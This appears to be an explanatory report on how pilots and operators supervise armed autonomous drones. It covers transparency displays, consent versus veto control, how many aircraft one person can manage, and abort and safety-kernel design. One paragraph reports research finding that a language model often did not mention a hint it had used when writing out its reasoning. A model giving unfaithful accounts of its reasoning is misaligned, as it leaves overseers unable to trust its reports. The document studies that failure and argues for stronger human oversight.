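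A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that labels given 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that such networks tended to be overconfident. Engineers can correct for this with test data, but the correction may fail when an enemy jams the sensors or flies an aircraft that the training data didn't include. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) makes a similar point about users, who have to readjust their reliance on a system when its performance fluctuates or another source contradicts it. The supervisor therefore needs to see evidence from outside the classifier as well as the classifier's confidence figure.

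### Three levels of transparency

Much of the research on such displays uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. The model sorts what the software should disclose into three levels.

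- **Level 1** covers the software's current state, goals, plans and proposed action. In an engagement, this might be an intention to attack a particular aircraft from the north.
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account, such as the evidence for the hostile label and the airspace it must avoid.
- **Level 3** covers the outcome it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in both.

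The second level lets a person correct the software using information it lacks. Chen and colleagues describe a planner that has weighed three constraints, one of which the operator knows is unimportant. In an engagement, the software might propose a long detour around a missile battery that ground forces destroyed an hour earlier. A supervisor who saw only the route could not tell that the detour was unnecessary.

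The levels don't depend on one another, so a designer can leave one out. Chen's group suggested that a person in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, but nobody had tested this when an Australian defence review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), was published. The shortcut makes sense for choosing a route but looks dangerous for a missile shot, because a proposed target and an 85% chance of a hit don't show whether the target is the right one.

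The original model also mainly covered the software's own plans and included little about which tasks belonged to the operator. Chen and colleagues later added this division of responsibilities. For a weapon, it matters as much as the three levels because it includes whether the software needs the operator's consent for the next step or can proceed unless the operator vetoes it.

### Experiments on planning for uncrewed vehicles

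*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model, in which college students directed uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles in a base-defence game. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative, but Plan A was not always better. The students had to judge the plans by factors such as the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and by intelligence messages that arrived before the mission.

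Every student used three displays. One showed only the basic plans, another added the software's reasons, and the most detailed also included its projections and uncertainty. Bhaskara reports the results for the two fuller displays and the gains from one display to the next, so the figures for the basic display can be calculated.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
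|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

With more transparency, the students accepted more of the good plans and fewer of the bad ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not more compliant or more suspicious in general. This is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the software's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The reasons helped with both kinds of plan. The last addition raised correct rejections by 14 points, but the two-point difference for the good plans was not statistically significant. Neither the students' reported workload nor their response time changed significantly.

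Even with the fullest display, the students accepted almost one bad plan in five. If they made errors at the same rates when reviewing 100 proposed attacks, five of them wrong, they would approve about one wrong attack and block about ten sound ones. Blocking a sound attack can also lead to deaths, if the target was about to fire on somebody. Real supervisors would probably approve more attacks, both sound and wrong, if the software were right 95% of the time. Still, the calculation suggests that a good display reduces mistaken approvals but doesn't eliminate them, so other safeguards have to stop the rest.

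According to Bhaskara, the recommendations in the experiment were sometimes wrong but the supporting information was always accurate. This is an important limitation for weapons, because the students never had to deal with false supporting information, such as a radar track that has jumped from one aircraft to its neighbour.

Mercado's team couldn't tell whether projections or uncertainty had helped, because their fullest display combined the two. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) separated them in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, again using the base-defence task. Their simplest display gave plans and reasons, the next added projections, and the last added uncertainty. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, participants performed best when uncertainty was included and their workload did not rise, but they took significantly longer to respond.

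Participants did not necessarily like the display that helped them most. In an early report of this work, users rated the version that showed uncertainty as the least usable, although Bhaskara notes that the report omitted the statistics needed to judge the difference. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues also warned in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017) that showing uncertainty might reduce usability and trust. An air force that chose its displays by pilot preference could therefore choose a less helpful one.

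### Information that made people worse

Showing the operator more information can also undo an earlier gain. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy while software called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group received only the suggestion. A second group also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third received the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

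Giving a reason for a suggestion made participants less likely to accept bad ones. Adding the age of the report behind the reason removed most of that benefit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since fog reported an hour ago might or might not have cleared. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons made little difference overall, but people prone to complacency did worse when given them.

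A weapon display should convey the age of its data by showing how far a target could have moved. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second could be anywhere within five kilometres of where the radar detected it twenty seconds ago, and a circle of that radius on the map is much easier to interpret than a timestamp.

In the first convoy experiment, the participants who performed worse also reported more trust in the software, so operators' trust may be a poor measure of how good a display is. Hou (2020), in *IMPACT*, listed transparency among six qualities that build trust in autonomous software, and used the list to design a decision aid for engaging targets. Trust is desirable only when it is warranted, and a better test of such an aid would be to plant wrong recommendations and count how many of them the operators rejected.

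### How well the findings hold up elsewhere

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. The evidence was most encouraging where people responded to proposals, which is also the task closest to giving consent. Several studies found that transparency improved their decisions, others found no difference, and none found that it made the decisions less accurate. Response times were inconsistent. Across all 17 experiments, only two recorded an increase in workload.

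The reviewers couldn't combine the results statistically because the studies measured different things and some reported few numbers. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who weren't experts in the task, typically students, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Results from students with no stake in the outcome may not carry over to a fighter pilot under attack.

Later work with professionals is somewhat reassuring. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an automated collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and recommends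 giving operators insight into the system's reasoning.

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control-room operators. Operators responded faster and noticed more problems when automation controlled individual components and the displays showed its activity next to those components. The third experiment is the most troubling for uncrewed aircraft. Software ran procedures across the whole plant and had its own separate displays. These displays brought no such benefits, and according to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators detected fewer deviations with them than without them.

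The reviewers suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the software at once, and that the extra screens distracted them. An F-22 pilot directing a drone from a tablet faces much the same problem, having to watch the sky, the fighter's instruments and a separate account of what the drone is doing. Evidence about a proposed target would probably help more on the main tactical display, beside the target's symbol. Supervising several aircraft at once would divide the pilot's attention further.

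### Do explanations help?

The planning experiments suggest that explanations improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answer questions from a law-school admission test. The participants received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported its answer.

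People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve the results further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a weapon system, the same effect would lead supervisors to approve more attacks on the wrong target while feeling better informed.

The two sets of results probably differ because only Mercado's students could use the explanations to check the advice. They could compare a stated reason, such as a vehicle's speed, with the requirements of the mission. A highlighted phrase in a book review doesn't allow this, because it only points to the part of the text that favours the AI's answer. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the advice. By this standard, "Hostile because its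 radar signature matches a fighter" is a weak explanation if the supervisor can't examine the signature. "Hostile because it has filed no flight plan" is better if the supervisor can look up the flight plans.

Explaining a recommendation can also make operators less likely to check it. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, greater transparency led airline pilots to do less checking of software's plans for diverting aircraft to other airports. This saves time when the plan is sound, but with a weapon it could strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence. A display might counter this by showing the strongest evidence against the target's label next to the evidence for it, although designers would have to test whether supervisors then refused too many sound attacks.

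### When the explanation doesn't match the software

All of this assumes that the explanation is true. With older software, which follows rules that engineers wrote, a display can report which rule produced the recommendation. A learned policy, which a computer acquires through training, turns situations into actions using a very large number of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to a reason in words. Engineers generally have to produce the explanation by some additional method, which can give a wrong explanation even when the policy's recommendation is right. Without details of the YFQ-44A's autonomy software, outsiders can't tell how far this problem applies to it.

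One common method fits a simpler model to the policy's behaviour and uses it to explain the policy's decisions. The two may agree in ordinary situations but differ in unusual ones, when a supervisor most needs the explanation. Another method produces a heat map of the inputs that seem to have mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by randomising the learned weights of image-recognition networks. Some methods still produced similar maps, although the networks had lost what they had learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) examined heat maps for game-playing policies and concluded that they were better for suggesting ideas about a policy than for explaining what it did.

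Explanations in fluent English may be the most persuasive, but they are not necessarily more faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a language model used the hint to reach its answer. In those cases, the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a supervisor reading a well-argued paragraph about a target cannot tell from the paragraph alone whether it describes what produced the label.

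A more dependable approach is to show the supervisor facts that do not depend on how the policy works, such as the radar return, the transponder code, the flight plan and the age of each. A supervisor who knows that an aircraft is transmitting an airliner's code would have good grounds to refuse the engagement. The software can also rerun its calculation with one input changed. If removing the transponder code leaves the label at "hostile, 90%", the supervisor learns that the code had little effect on the result, even if the written explanation gives it as a reason. This test measures the software's behaviour directly, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to change. It can also understate the effect of overlapping clues, since removing any one of them may make little difference.

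## Should silence mean yes, and how many aircraft can one person supervise?

A display only helps a supervisor who is looking at it when a decision is due. A fighter pilot who is also directing drones will often be looking elsewhere, so designers have to decide what the software does when nobody answers. Researchers call it "management by consent" when the software needs the supervisor's approval to act, and "management by exception" when the supervisor can only veto an action. This choice matters more as the number of aircraft grows, because a supervisor who is answering one prompt leaves the others unanswered.

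### What each arrangement does with silence

| The supervisor is... | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | No attack, so a sound one may be lost | The attack goes ahead unexamined |
| Late | The approval may refer to an outdated situation | The veto may come after release |
| Uncertain | The attack waits while the supervisor checks | The supervisor must veto or let the countdown run out |
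| Disconnected | No attack, unless the supervisor approved it before the link failed | The attack goes ahead, unless the software also requires a working link |

The software should discard an approval that arrives after the deadline and make a new proposal. Suppose a supervisor has 35 seconds to approve an attack and presses the button after 45. A target flying at 250 metres per second has by then moved more than 11 kilometres since the proposal appeared, so accepting the approval would apply the supervisor's consent to a situation the supervisor never saw. If a veto arrives after the weapon is released, only an abort can still help.

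Under management by exception, a supervisor with a vague suspicion must either veto before knowing whether anything is wrong, which may cancel a sound attack, or keep checking while the countdown runs. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied the dilemma of management by exception in air traffic control, using a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would handle the exceptions. A weapon designer could ease the problem with a "hold" command that pauses the countdown without cancelling the attack, though the target may escape during the pause.

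A lost link is worse, because the software receives the same silence from a supervisor who agrees and from one who never got the message. The software could refuse to proceed until the supervisor's station confirms that it displayed the prompt. That would detect a broken radio but not a supervisor who didn't see the prompt. Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, argued in January 2025 that a person in a nearby aircraft is less likely to be cut off from a drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. He may well be right, but the drone still needs a rule for when the link fails.

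### What pilots prefer and what they approve

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies*. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only after they approve, and they most often cited control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless they object, when time was short, workload was high or the task wasn't critical. An attack in air combat is often both urgent and critical, so the survey doesn't clearly show what these pilots would want there. About 78% of them said that automation had surprised them.

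Consent protects a pilot from a bad proposal only if the pilot recognises it as bad. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757, an airliner with a highly automated cockpit. The pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the cockpit automation was going to carry out a sound instruction wrongly.

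The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the action go ahead. They did particularly badly when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

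*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, also delete the altitude limits the pilot had already programmed for the descent. Pilots tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect, so they see the new runway and don't look for the missing limits. A supervisor of uncrewed aircraft could make the same mistake by checking the target carefully and approving the attack without noticing that the plan also moves a second drone off its patrol.

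*Human interaction with levels of automation and decision-aid fidelity…* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) directly compared consent and exception with people supervising up to four simulated uncrewed aircraft. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed that study and a 2004 follow-up, and concluded that consent gave the best performance and situation awareness and the most trust. When the software was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but trust improved when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

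That is decent evidence for consent with up to four aircraft, but it may not hold for a busier operator, who can fall behind on every aircraft when each step needs approval. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also cite experiments in which performance under consent fell sharply as workload increased, and one in which management by exception improved the scheduling and execution of tasks.

### Why an approval doesn't prove that anyone made a judgment

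The 757 pilots could refuse but often didn't, because they hadn't seen the problem. Operators can also stop looking for problems. In work that R. D. Dunlap presented in 2006, software proposed targets and routes for uncrewed combat aircraft, and the operator could accept the plan, reject it or submit another. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that weren't targets, having given consent each time.

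A log of approvals won't necessarily reveal whether a supervisor is reading the proposals. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it makes 20 proposals a day. On about one day in three, all 20 will be right. On those days, a careful supervisor and one who approves everything without reading would leave identical logs. Over a longer period, the careless supervisor would still have a 95% success rate, which an air force could mistake for good judgment.

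Better evidence would include how long the supervisor had to decide, what they looked at and whether they had any information from outside the software. A supervisor who approves one second after a prompt appears can't have checked the flight plan, unless they were already following that target. Refusals are also useful evidence, provided the supervisor refused the right proposals.

Requiring a second person to approve may protect against fewer errors than it seems to. Olson cites research in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors in the first's entries, because both had much the same picture of the situation. In an engagement, the second person should ideally have a separate source of information, such as a surveillance aircraft's own radar.

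Management by exception leaves even weaker evidence, because when an attack proceeds without a veto, the record doesn't show whether anyone was at the screen.

### The fan-out estimate

The number of aircraft determines how much time the supervisor has for each of these judgments. Researchers who worked on ground robots developed a simple estimate called fan-out, which is the number of vehicles that one person can effectively control:

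N = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave an aircraft alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore it to that level. If NT is 60 seconds and IT is 20, the operator can attend to three other aircraft while the first flies alone. Counting the first, the operator can supervise N = 60/20 + 1 = 4 aircraft.

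Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that aircraft also have to wait. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They added this waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 10 seconds per interaction, the example becomes 60/30 + 1 = 3. This cuts the operator's capacity by a quarter, even though the software performs as well and the operator works as fast as before.

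Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays in a simulation where each of 12 people supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. They tested four versions of the software, with three people using each. In the most automated version, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed within 30 seconds. Including waiting time lowered the estimate of how many aircraft one person could supervise by 36% in this version and by as much as 67% in the others. Failures to notice that an aircraft needed attention accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier scenario and 72% in the harder one.

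Three people per version is too few for precise percentages, but the main cause of delay is plausible and important, because operators won't work faster to fix a problem they haven't noticed. A version meant to help by highlighting upcoming busy periods and suggesting schedule changes led operators to spend so long improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

The veto version's smaller loss is an argument for management by exception. However, fan-out measures time, and an attack that goes ahead unexamined adds no waiting time. A system could therefore raise its estimated capacity by letting the operator miss more attacks. The 36% figure doesn't show how many wrong attacks a supervisor would have stopped.

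### Why the average overstates what is safe

In the original example, four aircraft each need 20 seconds of attention in every 80. Together they take up all 80 seconds, so the operator can cope only if the requests arrive one after another and the operator never rests. Cummings and Mitchell describe even their revised formula as an upper limit and don't claim that it predicts how many aircraft a person can control.

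The estimate assumes that the aircraft send requests independently, which is unlikely in combat because drones flying together see the same enemy. Suppose a formation appears and all four drones propose attacks at once, each with a 35-second deadline. If each decision takes 20 seconds, the operator finishes the first in time but doesn't finish the second until 40 seconds have passed. Under consent, the other three attacks lapse, while under exception they go ahead without anyone having finished examining them.

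Even with one drone removed, as the revised estimate would suggest, the operator could still judge only one attack in time, because two decisions need 40 seconds and only 35 are available. The safe number of simultaneous proposals depends on the deadline and the time each decision takes, while fan-out depends on how long aircraft can normally be left alone. Four aircraft might therefore be reasonable for a quiet patrol but far too many for the first minute of a fight.

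Switching between aircraft adds further delay because the supervisor has to remember what each was doing and which evidence mattered. Software could spread out its proposals or ask for one decision on the whole formation. Approving four attacks at once is faster, but the supervisor is less likely to examine each aircraft separately, and one may be an airliner that has strayed into the group.

### How many vehicles people have managed

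In the best-known experiment with larger numbers, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Operators had 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, performance on three separate measures fell significantly, as did situation awareness. The experiment also supported a more general limit, that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

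Under that 70% limit, the operator in the fan-out example could supervise only two aircraft. Three aircraft, each needing 20 seconds in every 80, would keep the operator busy 75% of the time if none had to wait. The limit came from people redirecting missiles, so it may not apply exactly to supervising aircraft, but it is a more sensible planning figure than 100%.

The result with twelve missiles doesn't show that a pilot could manage eight drones, because the missiles flew and navigated by themselves and weren't coming back, so the operators only had to deal with targets. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues classify this as consent over targets with full automation of flying and navigation. In the experiments they reviewed, people managed four or five aircraft when they had some help with navigation and still approved decisions about the mission. They managed eight to twelve only when navigation,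 mission decisions or both were more automated.

The comparison is rough because the categories were assigned afterwards and the experiments measured success in different ways. Still, it suggests that an air force can increase the number of aircraft one person supervises by automating the flying, while still requiring that person's consent for attacks.

The estimates for armed aircraft were lower. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a study of missions against air defences, which predicted that operators would do significantly worse with more than about five aircraft and that the best number was between two and four. Its model included missed targets and delays caused by the operator, as well as fuel and other running costs.

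More recent equipment seems to help, at least in civilian work. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a mixed-reality headset with a three-dimensional map and asked them to supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots managed 5 to 10 effectively, but with more they began to react to alerts instead of actively following the fleet. A study of six people inspecting buildings can't establish how many armed jets a pilot can handle, but the change in behaviour is worrying. An overloaded supervisor may start managing by exception even if nobody has chosen that mode, and will then depend on the software to flag its own mistakes.

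### The ratios proposed for American fighters

The Air Force hasn't published how many Collaborative Combat Aircraft it expects one pilot to direct. Past suggestions have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026).

The suggested number of drones per fighter has tended to rise. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, based the planned purchase of 1,000 drones on two for each of 500 fighters. In September 2024 he said he had started with a range of three to five and was now discussing bigger numbers, according to Janes. In January 2025 Kunkel said the ratios were "bigger than we thought", and that fairly simple autonomy had reduced pilots' workload enough to make this possible. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the exact number was classified.

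The figure of eight comes from Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35. Its chief executive said in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones. The company had a commercial interest in that claim because it was planning to bid for later drones in the programme. "Control" could mean only sending eight aircraft to new positions, which takes much less thought than judging eight attacks.

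If each interaction took 20 seconds, fan-out implies that each of eight drones would have to fly alone for 140 seconds between interactions, and the pilot would have no time left to fly the fighter. For the pilot to spend less than 70% of the time on the drones, each would have to fly alone for about three and a half minutes. That may be realistic on patrol, but the pilot would still have to fly, talk on the radio and watch for threats in the remaining 30%.

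In some public demonstrations, each pilot has commanded only one drone. The F-22 pilot in October 2026 directed one YFQ-44A. In another test, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command one airborne MQ-20, according to Airforce Technology. These flights tested whether the connections and controls worked, but they couldn't show what happens when several drones need an answer at the same time.

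On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, gave a much less optimistic account of workload at a military training conference. Speaking generally, he said operators already faced a "massive cognitive load" that was overwhelming them in real time. He then warned that connecting all the sensors on uncrewed aircraft could drown people in data. Trevithick quotes him as saying that the decisions have to be largely intuitive for the person in the fight.

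Cropsey's warning and Kunkel's claim can both be true, because easier commands can reduce one part of a pilot's workload while extra sensor data increases another. Cropsey gave no measurements or maximum number of aircraft per pilot. But he helps oversee the programme and was describing a problem the Air Force still has to solve before these aircraft enter service.

In July 2026 Kendall said that crews with drones were soundly beating crews without them in simulated fights and losing no crewed fighters, according to Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). He worried that the service would use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat. Saving lives is a strong reason to continue, and simulators let pilots practise far more often than real flights do. But a crew can win while approving attacks it hasn't examined, particularly if the simulation contains no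 airliners or misidentified friendly forces. Kendall didn't give the ratio of drones to crews in those fights or say how often the software proposed a wrong target.

A single drone-to-fighter ratio is therefore a poor safety limit. The Air Force could let a pilot direct several drones on patrol but allow only one or two to propose attacks at once. The others would keep their distance or continue tracking until the pilot was free. This would lose some of the advantage of numbers, but less than removing the drones would.

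### When a veto may be enough

Management by exception makes most sense in defence against very fast weapons. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. If several missiles arrive together, some could get through while a person approves each shot. Holding fire until an operator responds is therefore not a safe default for a ship under attack, because the delay could kill the crew.

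Cummings, Bruni and colleagues accept that management by exception, in which the software acts unless a person vetoes it, can work in urgent, high-risk settings, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor close to disaster. They consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is much more uncertain and people tend to accept what the software recommends. They report that the US Army's Patriot air-defence system destroyed two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war, when its operators had about 15 seconds to veto a shot.

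The reactor comparison is also limited because shutting down a healthy reactor loses money and electricity, while shooting down an airliner kills the people on board. The need for speed alone can't justify treating silence as approval. The software must also be very good at distinguishing its targets from anything it must not hit, which is easier for a missile diving at a ship than for an aircraft flying level at airliner speed. A defender could let the software fire at missiles unless a person vetoes the shot, within a small area and for a limited time, and still require consent before it fires at an aircraft.

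The argument for treating silence as consent is even weaker when the vehicle under attack has nobody on board. US policy lets some operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles skip the senior review, but waiting for consent may lead to the loss of a drone, while a mistaken shot may kill a crew. An air force might still accept the risk of a mistaken shot if losing the drone would expose a pilot flying beside it. A drone flying alone can turn away while it waits for an answer.

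## How late can an attack be stopped?

The effect of an abort depends on how far the attack has gone. Consent and vetoes both apply before a weapon leaves the aircraft. A supervisor who learns ten seconds after release that the target is an airliner needs an abort, and it may already be too late for one. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives whoever controls an uncrewed system the power to rescind an authorisation "at any time". But doing so may not stop the attack, because a missile in flight may have no radio to receive the order.

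### Before authorisation

At this stage the supervisor only has to refuse the attack. Deciding what the aircraft should do next is harder. A ground robot can stop and switch off its motors, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its safe state must both prevent the weapons from firing and put the aircraft on a path it can keep up for a while, such as circling in an agreed block of airspace.

The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) and NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) both require at least one safe state for each phase of operation. One state wouldn't be enough for the whole flight. Circling is sensible on patrol over friendly territory, but an aircraft that circles within range of enemy missiles may be shot down, so a planned route home would be better there.

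### Between authorisation and release

An abort is most useful before launch, because the missile is still attached to the aircraft. Stopping the attack then has few drawbacks, and the supervisor can usually authorise it again if the doubt that prompted the abort proves unfounded.

The abort should cancel the authorisation as well as the firing sequence. If it only pauses the sequence, the old authorisation remains in force, and the software might resume the attack when an unrelated fault clears. In a proper safe state at this stage, the missile is disarmed and another attempt requires new authorisation.

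Even before release, an attack can't literally be stopped "at any point". The software has short stretches that nothing may interrupt, because stopping halfway through a release could leave an armed missile hanging from the aircraft. NATO requires designers to fix the length of these stretches and have an external timer monitor them. An abort that arrives during one has to wait, but the designer knows the maximum delay. A late abort may also spare the target but leave a missile that no longer works, because many missiles run on single-use batteries.

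### After release, while the link works

Many missiles can't receive commands after launch, but operators can redirect some in flight, such as the US Navy's newer Tomahawk cruise missiles, over a satellite link. Friendly fire is a strong reason to want this ability. In December 2024, for example, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter.

A command might steer the missile away, disarm its warhead or destroy it. Steering away takes time and room to turn. A disarmed missile can still wreck an airliner by hitting it. Destroying the missile close to its target sends fragments onwards in roughly the same direction, and they land on somebody's territory. The safe state for a missile in flight therefore has to include a path clear of the target and an acceptable place for the wreckage to fall.

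Cutting off guidance from the launching aircraft is a poor substitute for an abort. A missile that still depends on that guidance may miss without it, but it may also switch on its seeker in the wrong place and find a different aircraft. Once its own seeker has locked on, the missile will continue its attack without guidance from the aircraft.

### After release, with no link

Without a link, nobody can change the attack, and only limits set before launch can end it. For a missile without a receiver, this stage begins at release, even if the supervisor's radio to the launching aircraft is working.

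If the missile has a receiver, designers must choose what it does when the messages stop. It can continue the attack unless someone tells it to stop, or it can abort once it no longer receives permission to continue. The second design puts the missile in a safe state after a lost link, but it also abandons sound attacks whenever the radio signal fades. That drawback seems acceptable for a weapon that searches for an hour, but it is harder to justify for a 20-second shot at an aircraft that several sources have identified.

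The launching aircraft may also be carrying more missiles. If it loses its link while an authorised attack is still pending, the cautious rule is to cancel that authorisation, because the missile is still on board and nobody can now correct a mistake.

### The time budget

An abort succeeds only if the whole chain from doubt to effect is fast enough:

noticing + deciding + acting + link delay + system response < time to effect

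System response is the time from the command's arrival until the weapon can no longer harm the target. The following figures are invented for a missile that accepts commands in flight.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | 12 |
| Deciding to abort | 8 |
| Operating the control | 2 |
| Link delay | 1 |
| System response | 3 |
| **Total** | **26** |

If the missile flies for 40 seconds, evidence of a mistake has to appear in the first 14 seconds for an abort to work. Evidence that appears at 20 seconds is too late, even though the missile is only halfway through its flight. If the flight lasts only 20 seconds, the decision to release the missile is the last effective control, even with a perfect radio link and an abort button on the display.

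People account for 22 of the 26 seconds. Halving both the link delay and the system response would save two seconds, while halving the time to notice would save six. An alarm that sounds when a target's label changes may help the supervisor more than a faster radio. A supervisor who is already watching the target might notice in three seconds, which would cut the total to 17 and leave a three-second window even in the 20-second flight. But a supervisor who must first spend 20 seconds finishing a decision about another drone needs 46 seconds, longer than either flight.

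Averages are also misleading, because if an abort typically takes 26 seconds in total, about half will take longer. If one abort in 20 takes more than 38 seconds, the evidence would have to appear within two seconds of launch to give a 95% chance of stopping the 40-second missile. An air force that advertises an abort control should say how often it works in time, and under what workload.

Both sets of guidance allow for operators who can't react in time to prevent an accident. One requires the software to return the system to a safe state by itself and report what happened. NASA's requires safety-critical software to respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazardous event. This works for faults that software can detect, such as a failed sensor, but not for a mislabelled airliner, because the software has detected nothing abnormal.

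### One action to stop, two to start

The published requirements make it easier to stop an attack than to start one. The Department of Defense's handbook requires that an operator be able to cancel with a single action that returns the system to a known safe state. For example, the operator must be able to terminate a missile launch and make the missile safe with one action. Starting anything hazardous takes two or more different actions, and the software must check that they come in the right order.

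If a person operates the wrong control once in 1,000 attempts, and the errors are independent, two separate actions will both go wrong about once in a million. Requiring two separate actions to abort would give the same protection but add delay when time is short. An "Are you sure?" prompt after somebody presses abort would break the single-action rule. The handbook lets the single action consist of pressing two keys at the same time, which guards against accidental presses without adding a step.

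The rule for starting an attack is hard to apply to management by exception, where the supervisor takes no action to start a particular attack. To meet the rule, a designer could count earlier actions, such as arming the weapons and choosing the mode, but an operator may have taken those an hour before the target appeared. These earlier actions help prevent someone from activating the system by accident, but they do little to prevent an accidental attack.

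After the operator acts, the system must confirm that it has accepted the command and is processing it. For critical functions, it must also give positive feedback that the function has occurred. An "abort sent" light doesn't meet the second requirement, because it shows only that the supervisor's station transmitted something. The supervisor needs to know whether the aircraft received the command and whether the missile is now safe. If no confirmation returns, the display should show this clearly, because there may still be time to repeat the command or warn a friendly pilot to turn away.

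NATO's guidance, AOP-52, has almost the same wording as the American handbook on cancellation and on starting hazardous functions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be. An older NATO agreement, STANAG 4404, also set safety requirements for computers that control munitions. Under the American handbook, engineers should adapt the requirements to each system, and the safety analyst must assess the risk where a system doesn't fully meet one. A weapon could therefore enter service without a single-action abort if somebody accepted that risk.

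### Why the abort must not depend on the software it stops

If one program chooses the target, runs the firing sequence and checks for an abort command, the same fault can make an abort necessary and prevent it. For example, the program may freeze with the firing command active and the abort unread.

Both sets of guidance address this with a safety kernel, a small protected program that enforces the most important safety rules. No other program may corrupt, misdirect, delay or inhibit it. Designers should keep it in memory that the rest of the computer can't overwrite. If the kernel fails, the system must detect the failure and return to a safe state. Where practical, safety-critical functions should run on a separate computer.

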